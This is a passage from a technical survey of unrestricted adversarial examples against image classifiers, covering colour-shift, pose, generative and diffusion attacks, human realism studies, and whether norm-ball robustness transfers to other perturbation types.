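The attack converts the image from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, saturation is how colourful it is, and value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers, a rough measure of brightness. The attack then shifts the hue of every pixel by the same amount δH and the saturation of every pixel by the same amount δS, and leaves value alone:

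$$x_H^*=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad x_S^*=\mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1),\qquad x_V^*=x_V$$

Shifting all pixels together keeps the picture smooth, while a separate random change to each pixel would look like noise. The change can still be as large as the format allows. For example, half a turn of the colour wheel turns a pure red pixel (1, 0, 0) cyan (0, 1, 1), changing all three numbers by 1.

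The attacker has only two numbers to choose, the changes in hue and saturation, so Hosseini and Poovendran simply guessed at random, up to 1,000 times per image. Extreme changes in saturation make a picture grey or garish, so the first guess changed only the hue, and later guesses allowed increasingly large changes in saturation. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10.

| Network | Unchanged images | Colour-shifted images |
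|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, trained on colour-shifted images as well | 89.9% | 69.1% |

A single random hue shift fooled the ordinary network on just over 14% of the images, so most of the attack's success came from repeated random tries. L∞ adversarial training gave almost no protection, as with rotations. Training on shifted colours helped considerably, but Hosseini and Poovendran expected a network trained this way to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes.

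The researchers relied on their own judgement that the objects remained recognisable and did not test this on other people. It is reasonable to assume that a colour shift preserves the class in CIFAR10, where colour does not define classes such as frogs and trucks, but it can make a lemon look like a lime.

Hosseini and Poovendran's method works less well on larger photographs. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues tried it on ImageNet in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), and it produced the label they wanted only 1.2% of the time, compared with 35.4% in the original CIFAR10 test. This is partly because ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten, so adjusting the method's two numbers is less likely to produce a particular label.

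### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

A photograph fixes the camera's view of an object, but a three-dimensional computer model does not. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used such models to test how classifiers respond when an object turns or moves in space. A renderer R draws the object in a pose w, which consists of three rotation angles and three position coordinates. The attacker looks for the pose that gives the highest score to a wrong label t:

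$$w^*=\arg\max_{w} f_t\big(R(w;\phi)\big)$$

Here φ stands for everything that stays fixed, including the object's shape and surface, the lighting and the background.

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the 30 best, 20 of vehicles and 10 of other things found near roads. To check that the renderings were realistic enough, they first rendered each object from 36 common viewpoints. The Inception-v3 network labelled 83.2% of these images correctly, slightly more than its 77.5% on real ImageNet photographs. When they then chose rotations and positions at random, the network was right in only 3.09% of poses for the median object.

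Small movements could also cause errors. Starting from poses the network had labelled correctly, Alcorn and colleagues varied one coordinate at a time and recorded the smallest change that led to a mistake. For rotations, this was typically between 8 and 10 degrees, depending on the axis.

The 3.09% figure covers all sampled poses, including any in which the object is too distant, too close or too oddly turned for a person to name, so it does not measure how often the network fails where people succeed. Alcorn and colleagues call labelling arbitrary poses an ill-posed task. Their stronger evidence comes from recognisable cases such as an overturned school bus, which the network also misclassified in real photographs.

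The high transfer rate from Inception-v3 to AlexNet mostly reflects AlexNet's general weakness on unusual views. AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, but it also misclassified 99.67% of randomly chosen poses. The two networks gave the same wrong label in only about 10% of cases.

Training on difficult poses protected the network mainly on objects it had already seen. After Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on poses of their 30 objects, its median error on random poses of those objects fell to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on seven new objects from the same classes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places this work on the boundary between adversarial robustness and generalisation to unfamiliar data, and the result for new objects supports that placement.

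### Searching a generator's latent space

A generative network can learn from examples how images of a certain kind vary, so nobody has to choose attributes such as colour and pose in advance. In 2017 the leading method was the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the other network tries to tell generated images from real ones. ("Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.) The space of all possible lists z is called the latent space. Moving a short distance in it usually changes the picture coherently, for example by thickening a pen stroke.

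Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched this space instead of the pixels. They trained a generator G and an inverter I, a further network that finds the latent point for a given image. The attack looks for the nearest latent point whose image changes the classifier's answer:

$$x^*=G(z^*),\qquad z^*=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\|\tilde z-I(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(\tilde z))\neq f(x)$$

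The search draws thousands of random points close to I(x) and widens the range step by step until one produces an input that changes the classifier's prediction. It needs only the classifier's predictions, so it can also attack models without gradients, such as random forests. Zhao and colleagues also used it on sentences, and found small rewordings that made Google Translate drop a verb from the German translation.

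The changes to images were easy to interpret. LeNet, a small neural network, classified a handwritten 5 as a 3 after the attack dimmed a vertical stroke. To make a classifier label a photograph of a church as a tower, the attack sharpened the roof, narrowed the buildings or turned a tree into a tower.

The tree example shows a flaw in the method. If the picture now contains a tower, "tower" may be a correct answer, but the formula requires only that the classifier's answer change. A classifier that correctly changes its answer therefore counts as fooled. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed small latent changes preserve the class, and that some larger changes did not seem to. They replied that the fast gradient sign method has the same problem when its budget is large. Hosseini and Poovendran did not count these images as semantic adversarial examples because the class may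 change.

Zhao and colleagues ran a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question. Participants judged that 88% of the images made to fool a random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those made to fool LeNet, which was more accurate and took larger latent changes to fool. They also judged which image was closer to the original. They did not say which digit they saw, so the study does not show how many images kept their class.

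### Images with no original

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, removed the original image from the attack and put human judgement into the definition. Let 𝒪 be the set of images that look realistic to people, and let o(x) be the label that people give to x. To the narrow definition of an adversarial example, Song and colleagues add that people must give the altered image the same label as the original. Their set of unrestricted adversarial examples needs no original:

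$$\mathcal{A}_u=\{x\in\mathcal{O}\;:\;o(x)\neq f(x)\}$$

This set includes every example that meets the narrow definition. It also includes every ordinary photograph the classifier gets wrong, because the broader definition doesn't require an attacker.

Song and colleagues used a class-conditional generator g(z, y) to find new members. It takes random numbers z and a requested label y. The generator came from AC-GAN, a design that adds an auxiliary classifier c to the usual pair of networks, and it is trained to produce images that pass as real and that c recognises as the requested class. They trained it on all the images in each dataset, including the test images, because they assumed that an attacker can collect many pictures.

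Suppose the attacker wants a picture that people label y_s and the target classifier f labels y_t. The attack keeps the trained generator fixed and adjusts z to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_0+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_1+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_2$$

The three terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_0=-\log f\big(y_t\mid g(z,y_s)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\big)$$

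$$\mathcal{L}_2=-\log c\big(y_s\mid g(z,y_s)\big)$$

L₀ is small when the target classifier gives the wrong label with high confidence. L₁ penalizes each of the m latent numbers that differs by more than ϵ from its value in the random starting point z⁰. Without this penalty, the search might find the same image for a class every time. L₂ is small when the auxiliary classifier assigns the image to the class that the attacker requested. Song and colleagues set λ₂ to zero in all the MNIST experiments, so the auxiliary classifier did not influence those searches.

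A second version of the attack also adds a small pixel change to the generated image, with an L∞ norm of at most 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets. If the generator only returned stored test images, this version would reduce to an ordinary norm-bounded attack such as PGD.

Song and colleagues paid online workers to label the results. Five workers chose a class or "N/A" for each image, and the majority vote determined its label. On real MNIST digits, the majority agreed with the dataset's label 99.6% of the time.

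The next table gives the results for adversarially trained networks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, and the task was to predict the dataset's label of female or male.

| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary images | PGD attack succeeds | Generated image succeeds | Generated image with pixel change succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
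| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column measures something different from the columns for generated images. PGD starts from a given test image and may fail to fool the network, while the generative attack restarts from a new random point after each failure, so every finished image fools the network. The generative attack's success rate is the share of finished images that people assign to the requested class, which leaves out abandoned attempts.

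### Why the certificates still hold

Song and colleagues also attacked two MNIST networks that had certified defences, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. No attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can succeed on more than 35.0% of images against the first network or 5.8% against the second. The generated digits succeeded 86.6% of the time against the first and 88.8% against the second.

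These figures do not contradict each other. A certificate for an image x₀ with label y is a proof that

$$\|x-x_0\|_\infty\leq 0.1\;\Longrightarrow\; f(x)=y$$

A certificate covers only images that differ from a certified image by at most 0.1 at every pixel. If people read a generated digit as a 4 and the network does not, the digit must differ from every certified 4 by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel. Many realistic 4s do, because two people's handwriting seldom matches that closely. Song and colleagues say they have not broken the certified defence, since they consider a different threat model, but their result shows how few realistic digits the certificates cover.

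An attacker could also leave the certified balls by allowing PGD larger perturbations. Song and colleagues raised the limit until PGD succeeded about as often as their own attack, then showed people pairs of images, one artificial and one a real digit, and asked them to pick the artificial one. For attacks on the Raghunathan network, people identified 92.9% of the PGD images and 76.8% of the generated ones. For attacks on the Kolter and Wong network, the figures were 87.6% and 78.2%. The generated digits were harder to spot, but people did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

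### Whether a generated image shows the intended class

When the classifier's prediction differs from the requested label, either the classifier is wrong or the generator has produced an image that is ambiguous or belongs to another class. An attack that searches for such disagreements will find both kinds.

Even a good generator can produce a large share of false successes. Suppose that 1% of its images do not show the requested class and the classifier never assigns them that class, but it misclassifies 1% of the remaining images. Then about half of the disagreements between the requested class and the classifier's label come from generator errors. Improving the classifier increases this share, because the classifier makes fewer mistakes while the generator's error rate stays the same.

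Of the images Song and colleagues generated as 1s, people accepted only 48.3% of those that fooled the Raghunathan network and 57.3% of those that fooled the Kolter and Wong network. For each of the other digits, people accepted more than 80%. *AT-GAN* (2019), which proposes another generative attack, argues that the auxiliary classifier cannot guarantee that an image looks realistic to people, so Song's method depends on human evaluation.

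Song and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect mostly valid images. A generator turns a short latent vector into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. For random linear functions, they proved a limit on how far a small change in the input can move the output on average, and this limit is lower for functions with few inputs and many outputs. A small change should therefore disturb the generator less than the classifier, so when the two disagree about an image's class, the classifier is more likely to be wrong. The human labels are much better evidence, because the proof assumes independent weights, which training does not produce, and they did not extend it to nonlinear networks.

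However, all five workers agreed on the label for only about 40% to 55% of the images, depending on the dataset. A majority vote treats three matching votes the same as five, so a stricter rule would lower the success rates. The organisers of the 2018 contest had to write their own rules for human labelling. A generated face shows no real person whose records could be checked, so its label depends entirely on what the raters think they see.

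Song and colleagues also tested networks that the attack had not targeted, using the MNIST images that had fooled the network of Mądry and colleagues and that people had accepted. A network of the same design but with ordinary training labelled 95.1% of them correctly, and two networks of another design scored 92.7% and 93.7%. Ambiguous digits would probably have caused more errors, so most of the accepted images seem to be clear digits that exploit a weakness specific to the targeted network. The high scores also show that the attack is less useful to someone who cannot examine the target, although adding the pixel change lowered the three scores to between 73.8% and 84.9%.

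### Three meanings of "unrestricted"

Song and colleagues first called their images "generative adversarial examples" and later renamed them "unrestricted adversarial examples". Brown and colleagues chose the word "unrestricted" for their contest at about the same time, and later papers applied it to a third kind of image, so the word now has three common uses.

| Use of the word | Needs an original image | Must look realistic or unedited |
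|---|---|---|
| An image generated from scratch | No | Yes |
| Any input whose class is clear to people | No | No |
| A large edit that still looks natural | Yes | Yes |

People must agree on the class in all three cases. A photograph of a frog recolored bright purple would qualify in a contest that accepts any unambiguous image, but not as a natural-looking edit. An unedited photograph that the classifier gets wrong also qualifies as an unambiguous input, but nobody has generated or edited it.

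The third use has a formal definition in *SCOOTER*, the framework for human evaluation. It requires an original x that the model classifies correctly, and a transformation that no Lp limit on the pixels describes. People must give x and the altered image x′ the same label, and the model must get x′ wrong. Finally, people's average ratings R of how real the images look must be close:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R(x)]\,\big|\leq\Delta$$

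This definition leaves out images made without an original, which Song and colleagues set out to produce. It also brings back a limit on how noticeable the change may be, measured by human ratings instead of a norm. The closest match among Gilmer and colleagues' action spaces is a combination of content-preserving and non-suspicious input, whereas the contest corresponds to content-constrained input.

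### Colour and texture edits

Bhattad and colleagues wanted heavily edited images that people would take for real photographs, and found Hosseini and Poovendran's colours unrealistic. A uniform colour shift changes everything, including grass and skin, whose natural colours people know. Bhattad and colleagues instead used a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs, which receives the lightness of each pixel and colour hints at a few points. Their attack, cAdv, adjusts the hints and their positions until the classifier gives the label the attacker chose.

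The colouring network also helps determine which colours to protect. Its confidence is high for a road, which is usually grey, and low for an umbrella, which could be any colour. In the version that Bhattad and colleagues preferred, the attack divides the image into eight groups of similar colours and starts with 50 hints of the true colours, taken from the four groups where the network is most confident. More hints keep the colours closer to the original but make the search harder.

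Altering the colouring network instead of the hints made the colours unnatural but informative. One picture took on a green tint when the target label was "golf cart", and a road turned blue when the target was "tench", a fish. This suggests that the classifier associates these labels with grass and water.

Their other attack, tAdv, adds texture from an image of the target class. It represents texture by how strongly different features of a neural network occur together, and minimises

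$$\alpha L_{texture}+\beta L_{adv}$$

The texture term measures how much the picture's texture differs from the borrowed image's, and the adversarial term favours the target label. Borrowed images that already resembled the original gave the most natural results.

The colour and texture attacks both produced the chosen label at least 98% of the time on three undefended ImageNet networks. Their images also survived some defences better than those from standard pixel attacks. After JPEG compression, colour attacks still fooled the network on 38% to 52% of the images, compared with about 12% for two pixel attacks. An adversarially trained network was harder to fool. Colour edits made for an undefended network fooled it in 10% to 19% of cases, and texture edits in 2% to 7%. The attacks had not been adapted to that network, so these figures probably understate what an attacker with full access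 to it could do.

In the human study, participants saw an edited photograph beside its original for three seconds and picked the more realistic one. They chose the edited version 43% to 48% of the time for colour and 41% to 43% for texture, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. Colour edits that stayed closer to the original looked more natural but transferred less well. As with Xiao and colleagues' warps, participants were not asked what the pictures showed.

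Other researchers refined the choice of colours. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes ColorFool, which divides the image into regions to find those where colour matters most, and ReColorAdv, which applies one learned colour transformation to every pixel. Some attacks on face classifiers instead change a single attribute, such as glasses, a beard or hair colour.

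### Diffusion models and better human studies

Song and colleagues worked with small images because GANs were difficult to train on large, varied datasets. Diffusion models have since made realistic generation much easier. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates an image by starting with noise and removing a little at a time. An attacker can steer this process towards an image that the target classifier misclassifies.

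Researchers do this in several ways. DiffAttack adjusts the latent representation of an existing photograph and uses the diffusion model's attention maps to hold the picture's structure in place. AdvPP draws images from a distribution that multiplies two preferences:

$$p_{adv}(x)=p_{vic}(x\mid y_t)\;p_{dis}(x\mid x_{ori})$$

The factor p_vic is high when the target classifier gives x the attacker's label, and p_dis is high when x is close in meaning to the original image. *VENOM* (2025) generates adversarial images from text descriptions, and *NatADiff* (2025) guides a diffusion model towards natural-looking ones. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) still uses a GAN. It evolves a population of latent vectors towards images that fool a classifier, which is a more organised form of Zhao and colleagues' random search.

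*SCOOTER* reports the most careful human test of such attacks. It ran six attacks on 2,966 ImageNet photographs, against a network adversarially trained to resist L∞ changes of 4/255. The 346 people who passed checks of their colour vision, understanding and attention each rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The table includes Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift and NCF, a 2022 attack that recolours each part of a scene with realistic colours from other photographs.

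| Attack | Method | Photographs on which it fooled the network | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

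The researchers used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the two average ratings differ by less than 0.2. An ordinary significance test cannot show that two groups are alike, because a small study may miss a difference. All six attacks failed by a wide margin. Even AdvPP, which rarely fooled the network, had a gap of 1.1 points. NCF fooled the network most often and received the lowest ratings. People rated the 2018 colour shift as more real than DiffAttack and both newer colour attacks.

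The low ratings for cAdv contrast with the near-even choices in Bhattad and colleagues' study. *SCOOTER* suggests that the original papers may have selected good examples, and that a robust network forces an attacker to make larger edits. The tasks also differed, since Bhattad and colleagues gave people only three seconds to compare two pictures. The two results are therefore compatible, and they show that edits may look natural when they fool an undefended network but not when they have to fool a robust one.

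The researchers also tried the language model GPT-4o as a cheaper judge, but it was least reliable on the attacks that people found hardest to spot. It gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the images from four of the attacks, compared with 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP.

Neither the human raters nor GPT-4o were asked to name the object, so their ratings don't settle whether the images kept their class. This matters most for ACA, whose images often resembled the originals only vaguely and showed the main object in an abstract form. An image with a low rating can still be unambiguous, since a strange red lizard like NCF's can still be easy to recognize as a lizard.

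Research on physical attacks has the same gap. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) simulates natural damage to traffic signs and reports that 32 people found the results almost as realistic as real signs. But a badly worn sign can look realistic and still be hard for a driver to read.

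## Whether robustness inside a norm ball carries over to other changes

L∞ adversarial training gave networks little protection against rotations, warps and large colour shifts. Researchers who work with norm balls can accept this and still defend the ball as a necessary first step. A network that fails under tiny changes will also fail under any larger set of changes that includes them, so it seems sensible to solve the small problem first and hope the solution carries over. The claim about failure is a point of logic, but the hope that the solution carries over is a prediction about training, so the two should be assessed separately.

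### What logic alone establishes

Let S(x) be the set of images that small changes to x can produce, and T(x) the set that content-preserving changes of any size can produce. For either set, the worst-case error of a classifier f is

$$R(f;S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x')\neq y\big)\Big]$$

If S(x) lies inside T(x) for every image, then

$$R(f;S)\leq R(f;T)$$

because an attacker with the larger set can copy any attack from the smaller one. For example, the CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% under small L∞ changes. If those changes preserve content, the network cannot score higher than 45.8% against an attacker who may use every content-preserving change. The condition matters, since on MNIST the usual radius of 0.3 already lets an attacker turn some digits into others.

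The inequality does not hold in reverse, since a network could be robust to every change in S and still fail on every image under T.

The same logic applies to any other part of T, so it is no reason to favour norm balls. Gilmer and colleagues use it to argue for starting with random content-preserving transformations instead. An attacker who applies these has fewer options than an expert who searches for the worst transformation, so a defence must withstand random transformations before it can withstand the expert.

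The case for starting with the norm ball therefore depends on how easy it is to evaluate and on whether its solutions generalise, as Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped in 2014. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues saw little sign that they did. In their view, the best defences essentially optimised the norm-ball score directly and did not seem to work under other threat models. Gilmer and colleagues cited an attack outside the L∞ threat model on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within that threat model.

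### Larger changes to fewer pixels

Mądry and colleagues had invited others to attack this network with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit. They used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which starts from an original x₀ and looks for an image x that minimises

$$c\,g(x,t)+\beta\|x-x_0\|_1+\|x-x_0\|_2^2$$

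The function g decreases as the score for a wrong label t increases relative to the other scores, until it exceeds them all by a chosen margin κ. The L1 term favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many.

Sharma and Chen made their images with three undefended networks of the same design and tried them on the defended one. The table shows how often the images caused any error on 1,000 test digits. The distances are averages over the successful images.

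| Attack | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

With the smallest margin, EAD's images have the same average L∞ distance as PGD's, but their total change is 14 times smaller. Sharma and Chen judged by eye that the EAD images were much less distorted.

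Sharma and Chen illustrated this comparison with images from the setting that succeeded 39.9% of the time. At κ = 30, the average L2 distance is greater than the 2.83 between Goodfellow's images of a 4 and a 9, and Sharma and Chen did not ask people which digits they saw. The experiment shows that resistance to changes of 0.3 per pixel does not extend to larger changes in fewer pixels, but it does not show how many of the stronger attacks left the digit intact.

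### Background pixels and stray lines

Gilmer and colleagues attacked the same network without trying to keep the change small in any norm. They required only that each altered image still clearly show the original digit, as a stand-in for a harasser's picture that must still show the victim.

In one test, the foreground was every pixel within two steps, horizontally or vertically, of a pixel brighter than 0.7. The attacker could change all the other pixels without limit. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although the pen strokes and a margin around them were untouched.

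In another test, they drew a line across the digit at a random position and angle, and repeated this until the network made a mistake. The median number of attempts was 6. The attack doesn't require knowing the network's weights, design or training data. It is less certain than the background attack to preserve the digit, since a badly placed line could make a 1 look like a 7.

### Why a larger ball does not help

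Training can fail when ε is raised enough for the ball to include these changes. Sharma and Chen retrained the MNIST network with PGD at ten values of ε. At 0.3, it scored 98.2% on clean digits and 91.1% under attack. At 0.4, both figures fell to 11.35%, which is the score a network gets by labeling every test digit a 1, and they stayed at about that level for every larger value.

From ε = 0.5 upwards, no training method could do better under attack. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, and the ball around every digit contains the same plain grey square. The network can give that square only one label, which is wrong for all the other digits. The failure at 0.4 came from the training method, because other researchers later built a network proven to be at least 87% accurate at that radius. But turning a black background pixel white is a change of 1, at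 least twice either radius.

The other norms have the same problem. A one-pixel-wide line from edge to edge changes up to 28 of the 784 pixels, so its L2 distance is at most √28, or about 5.29. An L2 ball of that radius around Goodfellow's 4 also contains his 9. An L0 ball of 28 pixels contains many altered digits that people read differently, since Tramèr and colleagues' successful L0 attacks changed 25.9 pixels on average. The background attack makes even larger changes, such as an L2 distance of 20, out of a possible 28, when 400 background pixels turn from black to white.

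A norm ball allows the same amount of change in every direction, but a digit can stay the same through very large changes to its background and only small changes to its strokes. Gilmer and colleagues therefore did not expect better norm-ball defences to stop their attack. Adversarial training could train the network on these background changes instead of those in a norm ball, but the network might then fail against lines added to the image.

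### Testing on changes left out of training

Gilmer and colleagues proposed a test of whether robustness carries over to other changes. Researchers would agree on several families of transformations that preserve content, such as rotations, added lines and new backgrounds. A defender could train on some of these families, and the evaluator would measure errors on the rest.

The held-out families are essential because networks can learn to handle one kind of distortion very well without becoming robust in general. Gilmer and colleagues mention that networks trained on the distorted text in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs, read it better than people do.

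A test of this kind also avoids the search for a worst case, which had led many papers to overstate their results. An evaluator applies random transformations and counts mistakes. But random changes find fewer errors than a deliberate attacker would, as Engstrom and colleagues had shown with rotations. Gilmer and colleagues therefore did not expect such tests to be sufficient against an intelligent attacker.

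### Transfer between kinds of attack

Later studies also tested networks on unfamiliar changes, but searched for the worst ones. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against one type of attack at a time, then tested each network against all five types. They used six or seven strengths of each type, for a total of 32 attacks.

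Three of the types were L∞, L2 and L1 changes. The fourth was an elastic warp similar to stAdv. The fifth limited the change after the mathematical transformation that JPEG compression uses:

$$\|\mathrm{JPEG}(x)-\mathrm{JPEG}(x')\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon$$

Testing several strengths matters because ε values for warps and for pixel changes have no common scale. If an evaluator tests strong warps and weak L∞ changes, warps will look more dangerous. Kang and colleagues chose each range so that training at the lowest strength hardly reduced clean accuracy, while the highest strength either greatly reduced accuracy or confused people.

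Training on strong warps improved accuracy against strong warps but generally lowered it against every other type of attack. Training on L2 changes was somewhat more useful than training on L∞ changes, since it gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks but higher accuracy against the other four types. Kang and colleagues were not sure that their search had found the worst warps, so the networks trained on warps may be less robust than measured.

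The same group then built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests defences against attacks held out of training and includes four new attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that existing defences provided little robustness to attacks not used in their training.

### Training against several attacks at once

If robustness does not transfer, a defender can train against every attack that seems likely. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, first showed that this can be impossible even on simple data. In their example, the label y is 1 or −1. One strong feature x₀ equals y with a fixed probability, and d weak features vary around a small average:

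$$x_i\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1),\qquad \eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$$

where α is a constant. Each weak feature says little about the label, but their sum says a lot. With 10,000 weak features and α = 2, each has an average of 0.02 in the direction of the label, and the sum has an average of 200.

An L∞ attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 reverses the averages of all the weak features but can hardly affect the strong one. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but can move the sum of the weak ones by only 2. A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature to resist L∞ changes and on the weak features to resist L1 changes. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can do both:

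$$\tfrac12\big[R(f;S_\infty)+R(f;S_1)\big]\geq\tfrac12$$

This average error is no lower than a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. They proved a similar result for L∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature to an unexpected position. The proofs do not show that real images force the same choice, because real images are much more complicated.

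For real images, Tramèr and Boneh attacked each training image in several ways and trained on whichever version gave the highest loss. They measured union accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every attack. On MNIST, they limited perturbations to 0.3 in L∞, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2.

| Training on MNIST | L∞ | L1 | L2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0% |
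| L∞ only | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 only | 0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0% |
| L2 only | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Strongest of the three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

On MNIST, L∞ training gave almost no protection against L1 and L2 changes. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an L∞ attacker who can raise each one by at most 0.3 cannot get past the threshold. Attackers can get past it by changing fewer pixels by a larger amount, which probably also explains Sharma and Chen's results.

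The threshold also weakened gradient-based attacks. A small change to a black pixel doesn't affect the layer's output, so an L1 or L2 attacker can't tell from the gradient that a larger change would work. Attacks that used only the network's decisions broke the defence. The network trained on all three attacks had also learned to apply a threshold, so part of its apparent L1 and L2 robustness during training was false.

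The results were better on CIFAR10, with budgets of 4/255 for L∞ and about 7.8 for L1. Training on both gave a union accuracy of 61.1%. Without a trade-off, it could have reached at most 66.2%, which is what the network trained only on L1 scored when tested only on L1. For L∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts, the union accuracy was 65.7%, compared with a possible 71.0%.

Union accuracy covers only attackers who use one type of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker divide the budget between two types, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted L∞ change. On networks trained on both rotation and L∞ changes, dividing the budget between them lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10. Dividing it between L∞ and L1 changes on CIFAR10 had less effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

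### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norm ball with the set of images within a small LPIPS distance of the original. Their perceptual adversarial training (PAT) otherwise follows the formula of Mądry and colleagues. The network that measures LPIPS distance can be a separate one or the classifier itself, in which case the distance changes during training.

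Moving an image back inside an LPIPS limit is much harder than clipping pixel values. Their main attack therefore replaces the limit ε with a penalty and looks for the altered image x̃ that maximises

$$L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. The full attack adjusts λ until the result falls within the limit. Training uses a faster version that skips this adjustment and may slightly exceed the limit.

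To check whether LPIPS matches human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers an original photograph and an attacked copy in random order and asked whether the two were the same or different. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen between them. The study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the two images were identical, workers called them different 4.1% of the time.

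The average LPIPS distance for each attack correlated more closely with how often people noticed the change (r = 0.94) than L2 distance or SSIM did. This strongly supports using LPIPS to set comparable limits for different attacks. But the correlation uses averages for whole attacks, so it does not show that LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change in a single image.

The next table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes at attack strengths set by the human study. JPEG is the attack from Kang and colleagues, and ReColorAdv applies one limited colour transformation to the whole image. The PAT network measured LPIPS with its own layers.

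| Test | Ordinary training | L∞ training | L2 training | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.1% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| L∞ | 0% | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| L2 | 0% | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG | 0% | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| stAdv warps | 0% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| ReColorAdv | 2.4% | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| All five attacks | 0% | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |

The PAT network had not been trained on any of the five attacks, yet its union accuracy was more than twice that of the next best network. On CIFAR10, the better version of PAT reached 27.8% against four attacks, while a network trained on all four reached 21.4% and took four times as long to train. However, the PAT version scored only 71.6% on unattacked images, compared with 84.0% for the other network.

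PAT did not use these attacks in training, but they were similar to those it did use. Nearly every image vulnerable to an L2 change or a warp was also vulnerable to an attack within the LPIPS limit. The result therefore shows that training on a wider set of changes helps, but it is weaker evidence that robustness extends beyond that set. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude visible patches from their threat model, and the same reasoning excludes the white backgrounds and stray lines described by Gilmer and colleagues.

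PAT also failed within its own limit, where the strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 2.4% on the ImageNet classes. The network had become robust to several familiar parts of the LPIPS set, but not to the set as a whole.

### Where L∞ training helps

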